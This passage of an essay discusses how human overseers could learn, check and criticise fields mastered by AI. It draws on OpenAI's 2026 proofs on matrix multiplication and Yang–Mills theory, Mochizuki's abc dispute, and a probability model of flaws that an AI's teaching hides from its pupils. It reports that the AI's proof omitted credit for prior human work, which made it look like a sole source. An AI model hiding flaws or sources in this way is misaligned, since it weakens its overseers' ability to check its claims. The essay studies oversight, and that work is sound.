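If 4/3 were greater than 3/*ω*, the left-hand side would exceed the right-hand side for large enough *a*. So 4/3 is at most 3/*ω*, and *ω* is at most 9/4.

This version also suggests that for decades specialists had lacked only one ingredient, a way to add up the contributions of several blocks that share one of their three parts. Doğan and colleagues took this idea, which is central to OpenAI's proof, and applied it to an object that Strassen had published in 1987. In a few lines they obtained a bound of about 2.321, already better than anything specialists had achieved with the object they had been refining since 1990.

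### How the readers learned

Specialists already knew much of the proof's language. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a catalogue of new concepts in OpenAI's October release, the 13-page argument reused several established techniques, including Strassen's asymptotic spectrum, a theory for comparing such problems when they become very large. Zuiddam had co-written a survey of that theory. OpenAI's paper called spectral points "tensor characters", and a reader who knew the theory could translate the new term immediately. An overseer who had learned only from the AI would not have known that other people had studied the same things under another name.

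Readers also invented language of their own. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, wanted an explicit method, which OpenAI's argument hadn't supplied. He started from a step that gets three polynomial products out of one longer product, and generalised it so that *c* longer products yield *c* + 2 shorter ones. The trick is to encode the polynomials as differences, so that most terms cancel when one adds up the results. This leaves a gap in the middle of the sum, where part of an extra product fits. Pass called such methods polynomial packings. Combining them many times gives any exponent above

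(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(*c* − 1)) ÷ log(1 + 2/*c*)

With *c* = 10, this is about 2.367, slightly below the old record, and it approaches 9/4 as *c* grows. The algorithm is useless in practice because it saves work only on impossibly large tables. But Pass had analyzed a machine's construction, found out what made it work, and given it a name that other people could use. The grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero's puzzles never analyzed and named its concepts in this way.

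Amanov and colleagues proved that no combination of the method's ingredients could give a bound below 9/4. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that 9/4 is the exact answer, so no other method can do better either. Knowing a method's limits is a large part of being able to criticise it, and here the readers worked out those limits themselves.

Amanov and colleagues disclose, however, that they used language models to understand OpenAI's proofs and to find proofs of the more general results. The exposition and the result about the method's limits were mainly their own. Another mathematician, Idrissi (2026), writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that when a model gives him a promising argument, he asks two or three other models to find what is wrong with it, then reads it critically himself. He doesn't treat their agreement as a vote, because their errors aren't independent, but their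 objections often save him time.

These people learned from AI much as the overseer hopes to, and they learned quickly. But they were specialists who had spent years among other specialists and could tell when a model's explanation made no sense. Nobody has shown that twenty people without that background could do the same.

Specialists had less time with the November proof, which is less familiar and longer, at 111 pages, and depends on companion papers. Maier wrote on 30 November that nobody had yet reported a public assessment by a specialist. However, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, two mathematicians outside OpenAI noticed that one step was itself a major result, which the company had overlooked. The step concerned how large a circuit must be to decide whether all the items in a list are different.

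### Proving the right theorem

Because a proof checker can't judge definitions, five experts reviewed OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. The physicist David Gross chaired the group. *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from KITP, the California institute where he works, describes the aim as interpreting an AI result.

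Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. In an earlier statement, Douglas and colleagues had said their main task was to make sure that the definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

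The committee could do this because physicists had a clear idea of what Yang–Mills theory was long before any AI worked on it. One member, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the prize problem the proof belongs to. If the AI had invented the theory as well as the proof, the committee would have had no independent definition to compare with the formal one. A group of overseers would have that problem with "brittle" schedules, and would have to decide for itself what it needed "brittle" to mean.

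Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the construction. Learners can use citations to find out who else has thought about a problem, and so whom to ask when something seems wrong. Leaving those names out of a proof makes the AI look more like a sole source than it is.

The committee at first withheld the proof material while checking it, which caused much controversy. On 25 November, it released everything it still had, marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems it already knew about. It also said physicists should set the rules for such releases through open discussion. The committee plans to recruit more experts and organise meetings to help people understand the results. In Longino's terms, it was setting up a venue for criticism, and other physicists had already criticised how it ran that venue.

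Mathematicians rushed to study the bound on *ω* because it was famous, but few AI results will get this much attention. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) counts 722 papers in OpenAI's October release, about 45 per cent of which include some Lean code. It reports that three papers without any have since been retracted because of a sign error. Because the same machine produced all the papers, mathematicians could not use authors' reputations to choose among the hundreds of less famous ones.

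Some people are trying to organise the work. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) proposes a public website where mathematicians can discuss, correct and eventually validate AI-generated results. OpenAI also has outside advisers on how to review and communicate its results. Its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) says that the pace of one model's progress had surprised the company's own mathematicians.

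### Mochizuki's new language

A human mathematician has also presented his colleagues with many unfamiliar concepts at once. In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University announced a proof of the abc conjecture. The proof relied on a long theory he had developed largely alone, which he called inter-universal Teichmüller theory.

The conjecture itself is easy to state. Take positive whole numbers with *a* + *b* = *c* and no common factor, and let *d* be the product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. Then for every *ε* greater than 0, only finitely many such triples satisfy

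*c* > *d*^(1 + *ε*)

For example, 3 + 125 = 128. The primes involved are 2, 3 and 5, so *d* is only 30 and *c* is unusually large. The conjecture implies that such cases are rare.

Three months later, O'Neil (2012) argued in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that Mochizuki did not yet have a proof. In her view, an argument becomes a proof only when its author can readily convince other mathematicians, and convincing them is the author's responsibility. In 2018, the mathematicians Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto discussing the argument with Mochizuki, and concluded that an essential step did not work. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood his theory. Several mathematicians who had studied the theory closely with him took his side.

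The papers appeared in 2021 in a journal published by Mochizuki's own institute, but the dispute continued. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* describes it as entrenched and extremely hard for outsiders to follow. Other mathematicians are now trying to keep anabelian geometry, the broader subject from which the theory grew, from being overshadowed by the conflict.

Mochizuki's pupils and colleagues did form a community that could discuss the theory fluently and teach it to others. But outsiders couldn't tell whether members agreed because they understood the disputed step, or whether the group counted people as understanding it only once they agreed. If a group treats every objection as a sign that the objector needs more lessons, no one it considers qualified can object. People who had learned from one AI could dismiss objections in the same way, and they might do so sincerely, since many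 objections from beginners really are misunderstandings.

Readers of OpenAI's proof could avoid this trap because they could test its result without accepting its concepts. Doğan and colleagues dropped the "tensor characters" and still arrived at 9/4. Scholze and Stix had no simpler route of their own to the abc conjecture, so they had to argue with Mochizuki about the theory he had invented.

### What a group of overseers would need

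The table compares these cases with a group learning a field that only an AI has mastered.

| Learners | How they could check a claim | Language they already shared | How they could disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players of the network game | By the points scored | Ordinary words for gains and losses | By copying a different player |
| Go players | By playing it out | Centuries of Go terms | By playing another move |
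| Readers of the *ω* proof | With Lean, or by proving it another way | Decades of work on the same problem | By replacing the AI's concepts |
| Readers of Mochizuki's theory | By judging a very long argument | Number theory, but few of the new concepts | By objecting, at the risk of seeming not to understand |
| Pupils of an AI in a new field | By experiment or simulation, where possible | Only what they bring from other fields | Only if the group protects disagreement |

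Numbers alone would not make such pupils good critics. In an invented example, suppose that the AI's teaching hides a share *s* of its flaws from all its pupils, perhaps because it taught them a faulty definition of "brittle". Each pupil independently has a chance *q* of noticing any other flaw. In a group of *n* pupils,

chance that somebody notices a flaw = (1 − *s*) × [1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ]

If *s* is 30 per cent and *q* is 20 per cent, a single overseer notices 14 per cent of flaws and a group of ten notices about 62 per cent. But even a thousand pupils could not notice more than 70 per cent, because the teaching would have hidden the other 30 per cent from all of them.

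To catch more, the group needs members who know something the AI didn't teach them. An electrical engineer might object that "brittle" doesn't account for how transformers overheat, and a hospital manager might ask what happens to patients during a short blackout. Neither would have to master the AI's field first. They would bring questions from communities that already exist, much as Barish brought experience of other large projects to LIGO and noticed its outdated lasers.

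Talking to one another would also improve the group's language. In the drawing experiments, outsiders found signs from groups of eight easier to learn than signs from isolated pairs, so twenty pupils who talked to each other would probably develop clearer terms than one pupil alone with the AI. Twenty pupils who had private lessons and then only compared the AI's answers would not get this benefit. They would be more like the hub groups in the gesture experiment, which agreed quickly because everyone copied the same person.

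The group would also need a way to judge who is competent that doesn't depend on how often they agree with the AI. It could give more weight to members who had caught planted flaws in parts of the field that people could check, and ask everyone to write down a judgement before hearing anyone else's. Employers could undermine this by rewarding overseers for approving plans quickly. A pupil who suspects a mistake needs time to investigate it, and must be free to be wrong fairly often without losing their place.

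The founders of such a group would remember how people argued in the fields they came from, but their successors might have learned only from the AI and its earlier pupils. In the network game, 6 of the 15 mixed populations lost the machine's strategy within four generations, and the loss was visible because their scores fell. A group of overseers could lose its founders' independent standards just as quickly, and its members might notice only that they disagreed with the AI less often.
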